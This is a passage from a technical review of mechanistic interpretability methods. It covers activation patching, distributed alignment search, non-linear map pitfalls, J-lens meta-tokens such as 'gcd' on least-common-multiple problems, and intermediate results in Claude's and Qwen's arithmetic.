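Makelov and colleagues show how such a search could go wrong. Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons, which hold x, 0 and x. Their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

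Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5. Patching along a direction that mixes the first two neurons equally changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The test succeeds because this output matches the source input's, yet the patch did not change the third neuron, which is the one that carries the number to the output. Instead, the patch took the difference between the two inputs from the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, and used it to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

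Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a shop and John then hands something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had traced how attention heads pass on which of the two names comes first, and found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little. They still used DAS to find a direction in that MLP's neurons that seemed to carry this information. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by 46.7% on average.

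At least three-quarters of the dimensions in that space have no effect on the MLP's output. When the researchers removed the part of their direction in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching all the MLP's neurons at once slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Intervening on it reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so the model, on average, preferred the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant later heads could not read.

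*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by several developers of DAS, disputes the word "illusion" and argues that the check can also reject a good direction. In the toy network, the direction of the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By the paper's calculation, patching with the remainder alone gives 1.8, far short of 5.

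That figure comes from using the remainder at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. But the rescaled check also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so it doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy case, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

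Wu and colleagues' stronger objection concerns GPT-2, where the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything. The model's preference between two names can halve without changing its answer, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a single component that reliably halves the preference matters.

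Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect for factual recall, but there they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and that it probably would not work on other facts.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues also found a strong direction in the residual stream after layer 8, with an IIA of about 70%, and almost nothing in the MLP. Geiger, who helped develop DAS and write the reply, later co-authored the 2024 version of the original paper. For arithmetic, the safest tests therefore patch the residual stream, evaluate on new inputs, and change the answer itself in most cases.

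### Backup components

Patching can also miss a quantity that the model uses. When researchers ablate attention heads, other heads sometimes compensate, so the answer hardly changes. If a model stores a + b at two sites, patching only one may leave the answer at 9.

A signal can also be spread over many components. When Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in the attention output of GPT-2's layer 8, they reached an IIA of about 48%. Each head on its own gave 0%, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20%.

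Copies of a quantity elsewhere in the model can hide the effect of patching one component. Researchers can therefore patch several components together, or patch the whole residual stream at one position, which includes everything earlier layers have written there. Copies at other positions could still hide an effect. If a patch has no effect, that is fair evidence that the model doesn't depend on that site alone, but weak evidence that it doesn't use the quantity at all.

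### Interventions that change the mechanism

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) raise the possibility that an intervention may change which route the model takes to its answer. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its working, on sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the working includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641.

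The model gave the counterfactual result at this step on only 21.1% of the 256 problems. The usual interpretation is that it made little use of the number it had written.

They then repeated the experiment while forcing the model's attention to follow patterns recorded on other, unaltered problems, and the figure rose to 73.3%. With patterns recorded on altered problems, it was 14.7%, so forcing the attention does not by itself explain the rise. Kang and colleagues conclude that the altered number changes the model's attention, which makes the next step depend on that number less than it normally would.

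Patching activations one layer at a time supports this. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the counterfactual result, while patches in earlier and later layers mostly failed. The researchers suggest that the model can still switch to another route to the answer after an early patch, and that a late patch comes after the answer is determined.

Forcing the attention is also an intervention, so 73.3% is not necessarily the true figure for normal use. The effect was also weaker at most other steps. But the experiment gives another reason to interpret a low IIA carefully, since the model may have stopped using a quantity once the researchers changed it. Comparing results across layers, and with attention both free and fixed, can help detect this.

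### How complex the map may be

DAS uses a linear map: R picks out straight directions in the activation space. A model may encode some quantities in other ways, for example as positions on a circle, and the theory of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

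- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm for the task has a map that gives it an IIA of 100%, as long as the patched values come from real inputs.

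The sum example shows roughly how this can happen. Because every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complex map can recover the input 2 + 3 + 4 from the activation, compute 2 + 3 itself, and put 5 in a slot labelled a + b. After the researchers replace the 5 with a 6, the map has to turn the slots back into an activation. It can produce one that makes the network answer 10, because such an activation exists. The same method would work for b + c.

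The theorem only proves that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They compared three kinds of map: one that used individual neurons, a linear one like that of DAS, and a non-linear one, which was a neural network whose size they could vary. On the puzzle of the two pairs, the non-linear map's IIA was almost perfect at all three layers of the network. The linear map's IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which by itself would suggest that the two comparisons were no longer present in that layer.

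The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on this puzzle even in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. Guessing would give about 50%.

The results were more extreme for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, tested on the task with the two names. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a non-linear map, IIA was close to 100% for randomly initialised models of every size tested. These models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover them. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a large enough non-linear map scored almost perfectly before, during and after this. The linear map's score followed the model's real ability much more closely and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

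This creates the dilemma in the title. A linear map may miss quantities that the model encodes non-linearly, while a more powerful map may create the structure it is supposed to find. No general rule determines how complex the map can be. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise checking how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

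Testing on new inputs helps show whether a map generalizes. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the non-linear map's IIA was low, so it had not captured a general method. Running the same search on a random network is another useful control, even for linear maps. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise IIA in small random networks, but began to raise it when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

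Sums need an extra check, because a linear map can compute a sum that the network has not. Suppose that a site holds three numbers a, b and c separately, as (2, 3, 4), and the network adds them all in one later step. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), rescaled to length one, can change a + b from 5 to 6. This gives (2.5, 3.5, 4), which adds up to 10. Patching along (0, 1, 1), also rescaled, can change b + c from 7 to 9. This gives (2, 4, 5), which adds up to 11. The site passes the test for both a + b and b + c, although the network has computed neither. If the site held only a + b and c, with no separate record of a and b, it would pass for a + b but fail for b + c and for a alone.

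## The "gcd" token on least-common-multiple problems

A July 2026 follow-up study of meta-tokens, by the researchers who had rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen3.6-27B, used "gcd" as one of its main cases. The token fired on every least-common-multiple (LCM) problem they tried. Intervening on the J-lens direction for "gcd" did not change the model's answers. But the researchers also built a separate direction for each value of the greatest common divisor. When they swapped the direction for 9 with the direction for 3, the model's answer for the LCM of 27 and 90 changed from the correct 270 to 810. A model that multiplies the two numbers and divides by their greatest common divisor would answer 810 if it took the divisor to be 3.

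### The prompts and the swaps

Each prompt was an unfinished statement of the form "The lcm of x and y is:". To make a problem with greatest common divisor g, the researchers picked two numbers m and n with no common factor and multiplied both by g. For 27 and 90, g is 9, m is 3 and n is 10. Both x and y had to be between 10 and 120, and g between 2 and 10. The researchers kept g small because each single digit is one token, so a divisor such as 9 could appear in a readout.

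The model had to answer immediately, without showing any working and without the usual chat formatting. The researchers used ten problems for each divisor and sampled 50 answers to each problem, with some randomness. They reported only interventions after which at least 90% of the answers still began with a number, which excludes cases where the intervention had broken the model.

To get a direction for each value of the divisor, the researchers ran the model on 20 problems for each g and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. They averaged the 20 vectors and subtracted the average over all the values of g:

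d_g = (average h on problems with divisor g) − (average of these averages)

They did this separately at every layer. A linear probe on the final layer also predicted the divisor reliably, which they took as a sign that the model represents the divisor's value. The probe is weaker evidence than the swaps, because the model has largely computed its answer by the final layer, and the probe could be using that answer.

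They tried two ways of swapping one value for another, each at a single layer and at every token of the prompt. The first is the exchange that Gurnee and colleagues used to turn Spanish into French, with the d_g directions in place of the J-lens directions:

c = V⁺(h − average)

h_new = h + γV(σ(c) − c)

Here V contains the two directions d_9 and d_3, and multiplying the activation by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each direction in the activation. σ swaps the two amounts, and γ sets the strength. The second method, called surgical, removes the activation's component along d_9 and then adds α times d_3.

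A made-up example in three dimensions shows the difference. Let d_9 be (2, 0, 0) and d_3 be (1, 1, 0), and let the activation, with the average subtracted, be (2.5, 0.5, 4). This equals one d_9, half a d_3 and a remainder of (0, 0, 4). Swapping the two amounts gives half a d_9 and one d_3, so the activation becomes (2, 1, 4). The surgical method first removes the component along d_9, leaving (0, 0.5, 4), and then adds d_3 to get (1, 1.5, 4). The results differ because the two directions overlap, so removing one also removes part of the other.

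Pushing the activations away from the direction for the true divisor made the model answer with wrong whole numbers, which shows only that the direction affects the answer in some way. The swaps had a more specific effect. The researchers report that the answer changed as if the divisor had the new value, but they quote two sampled answers, both giving 810 for 27 and 90, and no success rate.

Two examples show that the effect can happen, but the case for an algorithm depends a lot on how often it does. The model has 64 layers and each method has an adjustable strength, so 810 might have turned up in many different settings. A high rate at one fixed setting, across many pairs of numbers, would be much stronger evidence than a few good examples. Comparing the swap with random changes of the same size would also help. The text describes such controls for the study's other two main cases but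 not for this one.

### What 810 rules out

Suppose that the swap did exactly what it was meant to do, and changed the model's value for the greatest common divisor from 9 to 3 while leaving 27 and 90 alone. The candidate methods then predict:

| Method | Normal calculation | Calculation after the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the numbers, then divide by g | 2,430 ÷ 9 | 2,430 ÷ 3 | 810 |
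| Divide 90 by g, then multiply by 27 | 27 × 10 | 27 × 30 | 810 |
| Divide 27 by g, then multiply by 90 | 90 × 3 | 90 × 9 | 810 |
| Multiply g by cofactors that the swap doesn't affect | 9 × 3 × 10 | 3 × 3 × 10 | 90 |
| Multiply g by cofactors worked out from the new g | 9 × 3 × 10 | 3 × 9 × 30 | 810 |
| List multiples until one is common to both | 90, 180, 270 | No change | 270 |
| Take the highest power of each prime | 2 × 3³ × 5 | No change | 270 |

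An answer of 810 therefore counts against the last two methods, at least as the only route to the answer, since neither uses the greatest common divisor. It also counts against multiplying the divisor by cofactors that the model had already worked out separately, because a smaller divisor would then give a smaller answer.

The methods in four rows still predict 810. They all apply the same formula, ab/g, but in different orders. One way to distinguish them is to intervene on an intermediate value that only some of them compute. For example, the first method has to compute the product 2,430, while the second has to compute 90 ÷ 9 = 10.

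For example, the source problem could use 12 and 30, which have a product of 360, a greatest common divisor of 6 and an LCM of 60. If researchers found the part of the activations that holds the product and copied it into the run on 27 and 90, a model that multiplies first should answer 360 ÷ 9 = 40. If they instead copied the quotient 30 ÷ 6 = 5, a model that divides the second number first should answer 27 × 5 = 135. Neither 40 nor 135 is the correct answer to either problem.

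An easier test would use a divisor that divides the product but neither number. The greatest common divisor of 14 and 30 is 2, and their product is 420. If the divisor were changed to 4, multiplying first would give 420 ÷ 4 = 105 using only whole numbers, while dividing first would require a fraction, either 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 or 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5. If the model often answered 105, that would suggest it multiplies first, though it might instead divide first and handle the fraction correctly.

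None of this shows how the model finds the divisor. It might use Euclid's method of repeated remainders, in which 90 leaves 9 when divided by 27, and 27 leaves nothing when divided by 9. Or it might have learned to recognise multiples of 9 and pick the largest number that divides both numbers. The swap comes after the model has found the divisor, so it has the same effect in both cases.

### What else the swapped direction may carry

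The predictions in the table assume that d_9 and d_3 differ only in the value of the divisor. But d_9 and d_3 are averages over different sets of problems, so they could also reflect any other difference between the two sets.

The size of the answer is the most awkward example. The LCM is the product divided by g, and the numbers came from the same range for every g, so answers to problems with a divisor of 3 are nearly three times as large, on average, as answers to problems with a divisor of 9. If d_3 and d_9 encoded roughly how large the answer should be, replacing d_9 with d_3 would tend to raise the answer about threefold, even if the model did no division.

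A rough estimate of the answer's size could still produce 810 and not, say, 790, if the model also represents which numbers are multiples of both 27 and 90. The first few are 270, 540 and 810, so an estimate of about three times 270 would also lead to 810. If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, the swap only needs to change the first digit from 2 to 8, because 810 is the only three-digit common multiple that begins with 8.

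The same problem arises whenever the new divisor divides the old one, because ab/g is then a common multiple. Other swaps would avoid it. For 27 and 90, changing the divisor from 9 to 6 should give 405, changing it to 5 should give 486, and changing it to 10 should give 243. None of these is a multiple of 90, so a model choosing among common multiples should not produce them. The swap to 10 is especially useful because typical answers for divisors of 9 and 10 are similar in size.

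The directions may also carry information about the numbers in the question. Both numbers are multiples of 9 when their greatest common divisor is 9, but at most one of them is when it is 3. Because the researchers applied the swap at every token of the prompt, it could have changed how the model represented 27 or 90. If the swap had made the model treat 27 as 81, the answer would also be 810, the correct LCM of 81 and 90. This coincidence is unlikely, but a test on one pair of numbers can't rule it out.

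Merin (2026) shows in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* that a swap between class averages can act through the inputs. In one test, the language model Qwen2.5-7B had to work out a number b from a short equation and then use it to find another number. Merin swapped the directions for b's value at the end of its equation with those from another problem, using class averages much like d_9 and d_3. The model then wrote the other problem's b in 30% of pairs. This fell to 2% when Merin first removed the part of those directions that encoded a digit copied from the question, so most of the apparent effect of b had come from the copied digit.

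Merin also used pairs of questions with the same answer but different intermediate values, so that copying the answer across could not make a swap appear to work. For example, the LCM of 27 and 90 is 270, and so is the LCM of 27 and 30, but the pairs' greatest common divisors are 9 and 3. If researchers carried only the divisor from the second problem to the first, a model that computes the LCM as ab/g should answer 27 × 90 ÷ 3 = 810. If they carried over the answer instead, the output would still be 270. Carrying over both the 30 and the divisor would also give 270, while carrying over the 30 alone would give 27 × 30 ÷ 9 = 90.

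The researchers could build the class averages the same way. Like 27 and 90, the pair 45 and 54 has an LCM of 270 and a greatest common divisor of 9. The pairs 27 and 30 and 15 and 54 also have an LCM of 270, but their greatest common divisor is 3. Averages over many such matched sets would differ in the divisor but not in the size of the answer. They would still carry some information about the numbers in the question, so the researchers would have to remove that information separately or check that swapping it alone has no effect.

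The meta-token study therefore gives good reason to suspect that Qwen's answer depends on the greatest common divisor and that the model divides by it. The exact match with ab/g is hard to explain as general damage to the model's computation. The rival explanations require the model either to have a fairly precise estimate of the answer's size or to misread the question in a way that happens to give ab/g. Both become less plausible if the swap works for many different pairs and values. The researchers call the result causal evidence that the model uses this algorithm, but say they did not try to show that it is the only one. A model could use the divisor and also recall some LCMs from memory, particularly for common pairs such as 10 and 15.

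### The word and the value

The J-lens direction for "gcd" had no causal effect, although the directions for the divisor's value did. One of several possible reasons is that the word appears only because the model learned to associate it with least common multiples. Another model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, may have a similar association. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internals of open models, lists a Gemma feature (a direction that an automatic method picked out of the model's activations) labeled "GCD and LCM algorithms explained". A language model wrote the label, so it may not be accurate, but it suggests that Gemma groups the two topics.

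Or the word may name a step that the model performs, while the rest of the calculation uses only that step's result. A person dividing 2,430 by 9 doesn't need to keep in mind that 9 is called the greatest common divisor. Removing the label wouldn't affect their answer, but changing the 9 would. The researchers interpret their result in roughly this way, arguing that a token can indicate the right algorithm even when its own direction plays no part in the computation.

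A third possibility is that the J-lens direction only roughly approximates the direction the model uses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to talk about one concept after another. They computed a vector for each concept by taking its average activation and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 J-lens directions could express only 6–7% of the variance in a typical vector. If the d_g vectors in Qwen are similar, the lens misses most of what they contain.

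However, that small part strongly affected what Claude said about its own thoughts. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude think of an item in some category and then name it, swapping the J-lens part of the concept vectors brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining 93% or so at the same strength did this in only 5%. The "gcd" direction may likewise affect whether Qwen mentions greatest common divisors when it explains an LCM, without affecting the calculation. Testing that would require a prompt that asks for the method instead of the answer.

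We cannot decide between these explanations from the readout alone. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which applies the J-lens to addition in the open model Olmo 3, likewise does not treat its readouts as evidence that the model uses the information. Because "gcd" fired on every LCM problem, we also cannot use it to distinguish problems where the model uses the divisor from any where it does not. That would require a model, or a set of LCM problems, where other evidence shows that the divisor plays no role. If "gcd" fired there too, its presence would reflect the topic of the problem.

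### A token whose own direction did matter

The first meta-tokens that the group found behaved differently. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does this mean" and "this sentence", that appeared when Qwen read text whose purpose was unclear, including lines of poetry, crossword clues and puns. They mostly disappeared when a prefix such as "A poem:" made the context obvious.

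Here the researchers steered with the J-lens directions of the four tokens themselves. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun on "beat". When they pushed its activations away from these directions, it praised the egg as a nutritious breakfast. In another example, steering stopped the model from rhyming when it continued a poem.

The researchers used two prompts for each of three kinds of wordplay and sampled 50 answers to each prompt. For each prompt and direction, they steered as strongly as they could while keeping the model coherent. Another language model judged how often the answers recognised the context, counting only those that were coherent and on topic. Steering against the meta-tokens consistently lowered this rate, while steering against random tokens had little or no effect.

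The effect depended on how the researchers intervened. Steering at any one position did not work. They had to steer at both the punctuation and the formatting tokens after it, or, in the poems, at every position. Removing the component along each direction generally had no effect either. Their explanation is that a J-lens direction only approximates the real one, so removing it leaves part of the concept in place, and a stronger push in the opposite direction cancels the rest. This is plausible, but a push past zero may also create a state the model never reaches on its own.

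The *Review* leaves open whether the tokens represent a decision to work out the context or mark confusion. They also appeared on a string of random letters and digits with no hidden meaning, which fits confusion at least as well.

These experiments show more about the token than the LCM result does, but less about the algorithm. The directions that produced the words changed what the model did, but "fails to notice the pun" is a broad outcome that several kinds of interference could produce, whereas 810 is a specific number that the researchers could have predicted in advance. No one has yet specified the steps a model takes to recognize a pun, so there is no intermediate value to replace and no exact answer to check.

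The study's other main case has the same limitation. On open-ended questions, a Chinese token meaning "most likely" often fired before the model gave several possible answers. Asked where John went for more pencils, the model normally listed some likely places. With the token's direction suppressed, it answered that he went to the stationery store. On each of five prompts, the unsteered model committed to a single answer less than 12% of the time. Steering raised this rate significantly, but random directions did not.

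### "Stack" and "xor"

The researchers noticed two more candidates like "gcd". The token "stack" appeared on questions about whether brackets are balanced, and "xor" appeared on questions about finding repeats in a list. Both are names of standard tools for these problems, so the researchers point out that the tokens could be associations from training. They did not investigate either token closely. The tests below illustrate how one could find out, and do not come from the study.

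A stack is a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. To check brackets, a program adds each opening bracket to the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the top item and checks that the two match. A simpler program could keep one counter for each type of bracket, adding 1 for an opening bracket and subtracting 1 for a closing one. It would accept the string if no counter ever drops below 0 and all end at 0.

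The two programs agree on many strings, including "([])" and "(]", but disagree on "([)]". The second program accepts it because both counters go up to 1 and back to 0. The program with the stack rejects it because the top item is "[" when the ")" arrives. If a model in which "stack" fires accepts this string and others like it, it is probably not using a stack. If it rejects them, it is not using the counters, but it may not be using a stack either. For instance, it could repeatedly delete neighbouring pairs such as "()" and "[]" and check whether anything is left.

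An intervention could help show whether the model uses a stack or counters. Reading "([" or "[(" leaves both counters at 1 but puts the brackets on the stack in a different order. Researchers could run the model on the balanced string "([])" and replace its state after the first two brackets with its state after "[(". A model that uses a stack should then reject the string, because "]" doesn't match the "(" on top of the stack, while a model that uses counters should still accept it.

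Xor compares two binary numbers digit by digit, giving 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. Any number xored with itself gives 0, and the order doesn't matter, so xoring all the numbers in a list finds the one that has no partner. In 5, 3, 5, the two 5s cancel and leave 3. Counting how often each number occurs and picking the one that occurs once also gives 3.

The two methods give different answers on the list 5, 5, 5, 3. With xor, two of the 5s cancel, and combining the remaining 5 (101 in binary) with 3 (011) gives 110, which is 6. Counting gives 3. An answer of 6 would be hard to explain without something like xor, since 6 is not in the list. An answer of 3 would be less decisive, because a capable model might notice that the list breaks the usual rule that every other number comes in pairs, and switch to counting.

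Replacing an intermediate value avoids that problem, because the list can follow the rule. The running result after two numbers is 6 for the list 5, 3, 5 and 10 for the list 9, 3, 9. If researchers copied the 10 over the 6 in the first problem, a model using xor would combine 10 (1010) with the final 5 (0101) and answer 15, which is in neither list.

### Searching for more meta-tokens

Finding such tokens by reading through readouts is slow, so the researchers built an automated search. They applied the J-lens to between 500 and 1,000 samples from each of many datasets. These included web text in six languages, factual questions, school mathematics, court cases, everyday dialogue and programming sessions. A token counted as firing on a sample if it reached the top 20 at any position, at any layer from about 20 to 62. A language model then proposed candidate meta-tokens, each with a hypothesis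 about the processing it might indicate. The candidates went through four filters before a person looked at them:

- Prevalence kept tokens that fired on many samples in a dataset.
- Position favoured tokens that fired on commas, line breaks, the ends of sentences and the markers between speakers, where interesting candidates often turned up.
- Obviousness removed tokens that a probe could predict from simple features of the text, such as shared words.
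- A language model judged how closely each token was related to its context, and the search kept the unrelated ones.

The search found "gcd" and the hedging token, but its other results disappointed the researchers. Most of the common candidates were predictable from the text, and only a handful of the less obvious ones passed every filter. The researchers list some candidates they did not validate. One, a token meaning "to press with further questions", appeared when a user kept following up on an earlier step. Another, meaning "to quote or cite", appeared when the model read factual accounts such as court cases.

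The filters are good at removing words that merely echo the text, but they are less useful for names of algorithms. An algorithm's name is usually related to the problem it solves, so a strict judge of relatedness would tend to reject "gcd" on an LCM problem, and a loose one would accept it, whether or not the model computes a divisor. Determining whether it does requires an intervention, and the search did not include one.

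The researchers mainly blame the vocabulary for the low yield, because few descriptions of a computation fit in a single token. They suspect that they found more with Qwen than they would have with an English-only vocabulary, because one Chinese token can hold a whole phrase. Lenses for longer phrases have since appeared. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lenses for eight models, includes one for Qwen3.6-27B that ranks up to 13,731 words and phrases, such as "what this means".

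That lens needs a list of phrases in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) introduced Concept Lens, which has the model generate the phrases. It takes likely first words from a token-level lens, has the model complete them into phrases, and ranks each phrase by how well the phrase's representation matches the activation. When applied to Qwen3-14B on two counting problems that both have the answer 6, it read out "combinations formula" for one and "permutations without repetition" for the other.

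These phrases come closer to naming a method than "gcd" does, and they differ between two problems with the same answer. But the problems are also worded differently, and a model could recognise a question about combinations without using the formula. Gong and colleagues tested their directions causally on fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, where replacing one concept with another brought the new answer into the top ten and pushed the old one out in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model and the lens. For the counting problems, they report only the readouts.

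## Intermediate results that appear during multi-step sums

Intermediate results are easier to tie to a calculation than a word like "gcd", which is the same on every problem. If a model works through a long sum in steps, each step produces a particular number, so researchers can predict which numbers should appear, in what order, and how the answer should change if one is replaced.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for intermediate results using the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49 without writing out any steps. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at the last token of the prompt and recorded how highly it ranked 21 (4 + 17), 42 (21 * 2) and 49 (42 + 7).

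None of the three numbers appeared in roughly the first third of the layers. They then rose together until about 71% of the way through the model, where they separated and 21 ranked first. The number 42 ranked first about 8 percentage points later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

The gap between the peaks for 21 and 42 is small compared with the resolution of the measurement. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4 points apart, and the peaks are about two samples apart. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* notes that the real division may be less sharp than the graph suggests, but still finds the separate bands compelling.

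### What the order shows

The model could reach 49 in several ways:

| Procedure | Results along the way |
|---|---|
| Add inside the bracket, double, add 7 | 21, 42, 49 |
| Multiply out the bracket, add the parts, add 7 | 8, 34, 42, 49 |
| Multiply out the bracket, add 7 to the second part, add the first | 8, 34, 41, 49 |

The appearance of 42 is evidence against the last procedure, but it fits the other two equally well. Only 21 distinguishes between those two. Gurnee and colleagues don't report ranks for 8 and 34, which would have been a useful comparison.

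The number 21 could also appear in the readouts even if the model doesn't use it to calculate the answer. A model may add 4 and 17 as soon as it reads "4 + 17", much as it retrieves "Chicago" on reading "Michael Jordan", and then reach the answer by multiplying out the bracket. This is less likely because 21 peaks just before the number that would depend on it, but ruling it out requires an intervention.

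### Replacing each number in turn

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues replaced each of the three numbers with other values. To change 21 to some value v, they averaged the residual stream over many prompts in which the bracket came to v, and subtracted the average over prompts in which it came to 21:

h_new = h + (average h when the bracket is v) − (average h when the bracket is 21)

They did this at one layer at a time and measured the score of the answer that v implies, minus the score of 49. Above zero, the model prefers the new answer. They treated 42 and 49 the same way. The values of v in this table are only illustrations:

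| Number replaced | Answer it implies | Example | Where the patch changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2v + 7 | v = 30 gives 67 | About 71% of the way through |
| 42 | v + 7 | v = 50 gives 57 | About 79% of the way through |
| 49 | v | v = 60 gives 60 | The last few layers |

These are almost exactly the depths at which each number reached the top of the readout. The directions came from averages rather than the J-lens, so the lens is unlikely to have produced the agreement, as the *Review* also argues.

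Patching 21 had no effect in earlier or later layers. Because it had no effect in later layers, the patch probably carried little information about the final answer. The averages would have contained the new answer if, for example, every prompt used for them had ended in "* 2 + 7", since all the prompts with 30 in the bracket would then have had the answer 67. In the last layers, the difference between the averages would have been largely the difference between 67 and 49, and adding it there should have changed the model's answer.

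However, the patch may have carried information about the numbers in the bracket. The numbers in a bracket that comes to 30 are larger on average than those in a bracket that comes to 21. If the patch also raised the model's stored values for the two numbers, a model that multiplies out the bracket would arrive at 2v + 7 too. This would require a convenient encoding of the two numbers, but the patch alone can't rule it out.

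### The same number in two places

A further experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, avoids this problem. The researchers used the J-lens directions for single tokens and exchanged one for another, as they had exchanged "Spanish" for "French". They made each swap at every token, across the upper half of the layers:

| Swap | Implied calculation | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
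| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

In all three cases the implied answer went from a negligible probability to the model's top prediction.

The direction for 63 comes from its average effect on the model saying "63" in ordinary text, so there is no reason for it to contain larger values of 4 and 17. Swapping it in also led to different answers depending on which number it replaced. If it had only pushed the model towards a particular answer, both swaps should have pushed the model towards the same one.

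The answer 133 is the best evidence that Sonnet adds inside the bracket first, because a model that multiplies out has no 21 to replace. The two answers of 70 fit either procedure, since multiplying out gives 12 + 51 + 7, which is also 70.

Like "gcd", "doubled" names something the model does and is in neither the prompt nor the answer. But swapping the direction for "doubled" changed the answer in the way the word's meaning would suggest, while intervening on the direction for "gcd" had no effect. This may be because "doubled" includes a value. The researchers found no separate 2 in the readable part of the calculation, and they suggest that the model had merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. The calculation needs that 2, whereas the word "gcd" doesn't specify whether the divisor is 3 or 9.

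They found "doubled" with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each readable concept contributes to later ones. The graph is a rough guide, because most of the influence on the answer came from parts of the activations that they could not identify with the J-lens, and the node for 21 also included near misses such as 26 and 29. The link from "doubled" to 42 looked fairly weak in the graph, although the swap had a strong effect.

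The two additions were harder to detect. Swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had essentially no effect, and the researchers conclude that the first addition takes place outside the part of the model's state that the J-lens reads. However, the swaps began only halfway through the model, which may have been too late to affect that addition. Swapping the final 7 made the answer implied by the new number much more likely, but 49 remained the most likely answer. The experiments therefore give good evidence about how Sonnet uses 21, but very little about how it gets 21 from 4 and 17.

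### Unspoken steps in factual questions

All of these patches and swaps used one expression. Gurnee and colleagues tested steps that the model doesn't write out on a larger scale, using factual questions. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

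They used 50 such questions and chose each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. After the swap, the answer implied by the replacement was the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

However, the direction for "ant" might contain a little of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer and the model would not need to use "ant" as a step. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly, 8 for 6, and compared the depths at which the two kinds of swap worked. If swapping the animals worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

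The *Review* considers a subtler version of the same worry. The model might build both "France" and "Paris" by adding "country" or "capital" to a general direction for Frenchness. It could then compute in parallel that the answer is French and that it is a capital, without first identifying the country. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should be about equally effective in the middle layers, but in Claude, swapping the intermediate was clearly more effective there. Qwen3.6-27B does not provide the same evidence, because swapping the answer always worked better in that model.

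Another experiment asked how much of a concept's effect comes from the part that the J-lens can read. For each unspoken concept, such as China, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then split this average into a combination of 25 J-lens directions, which typically explained only 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 questions, they swapped concepts using each part:

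| What they swapped | Trials in which the implied answer came top |
|---|---|
| The tokens' own J-lens directions | 60% |
| The readable part of the average | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the readable part held at its normal value | 6% |

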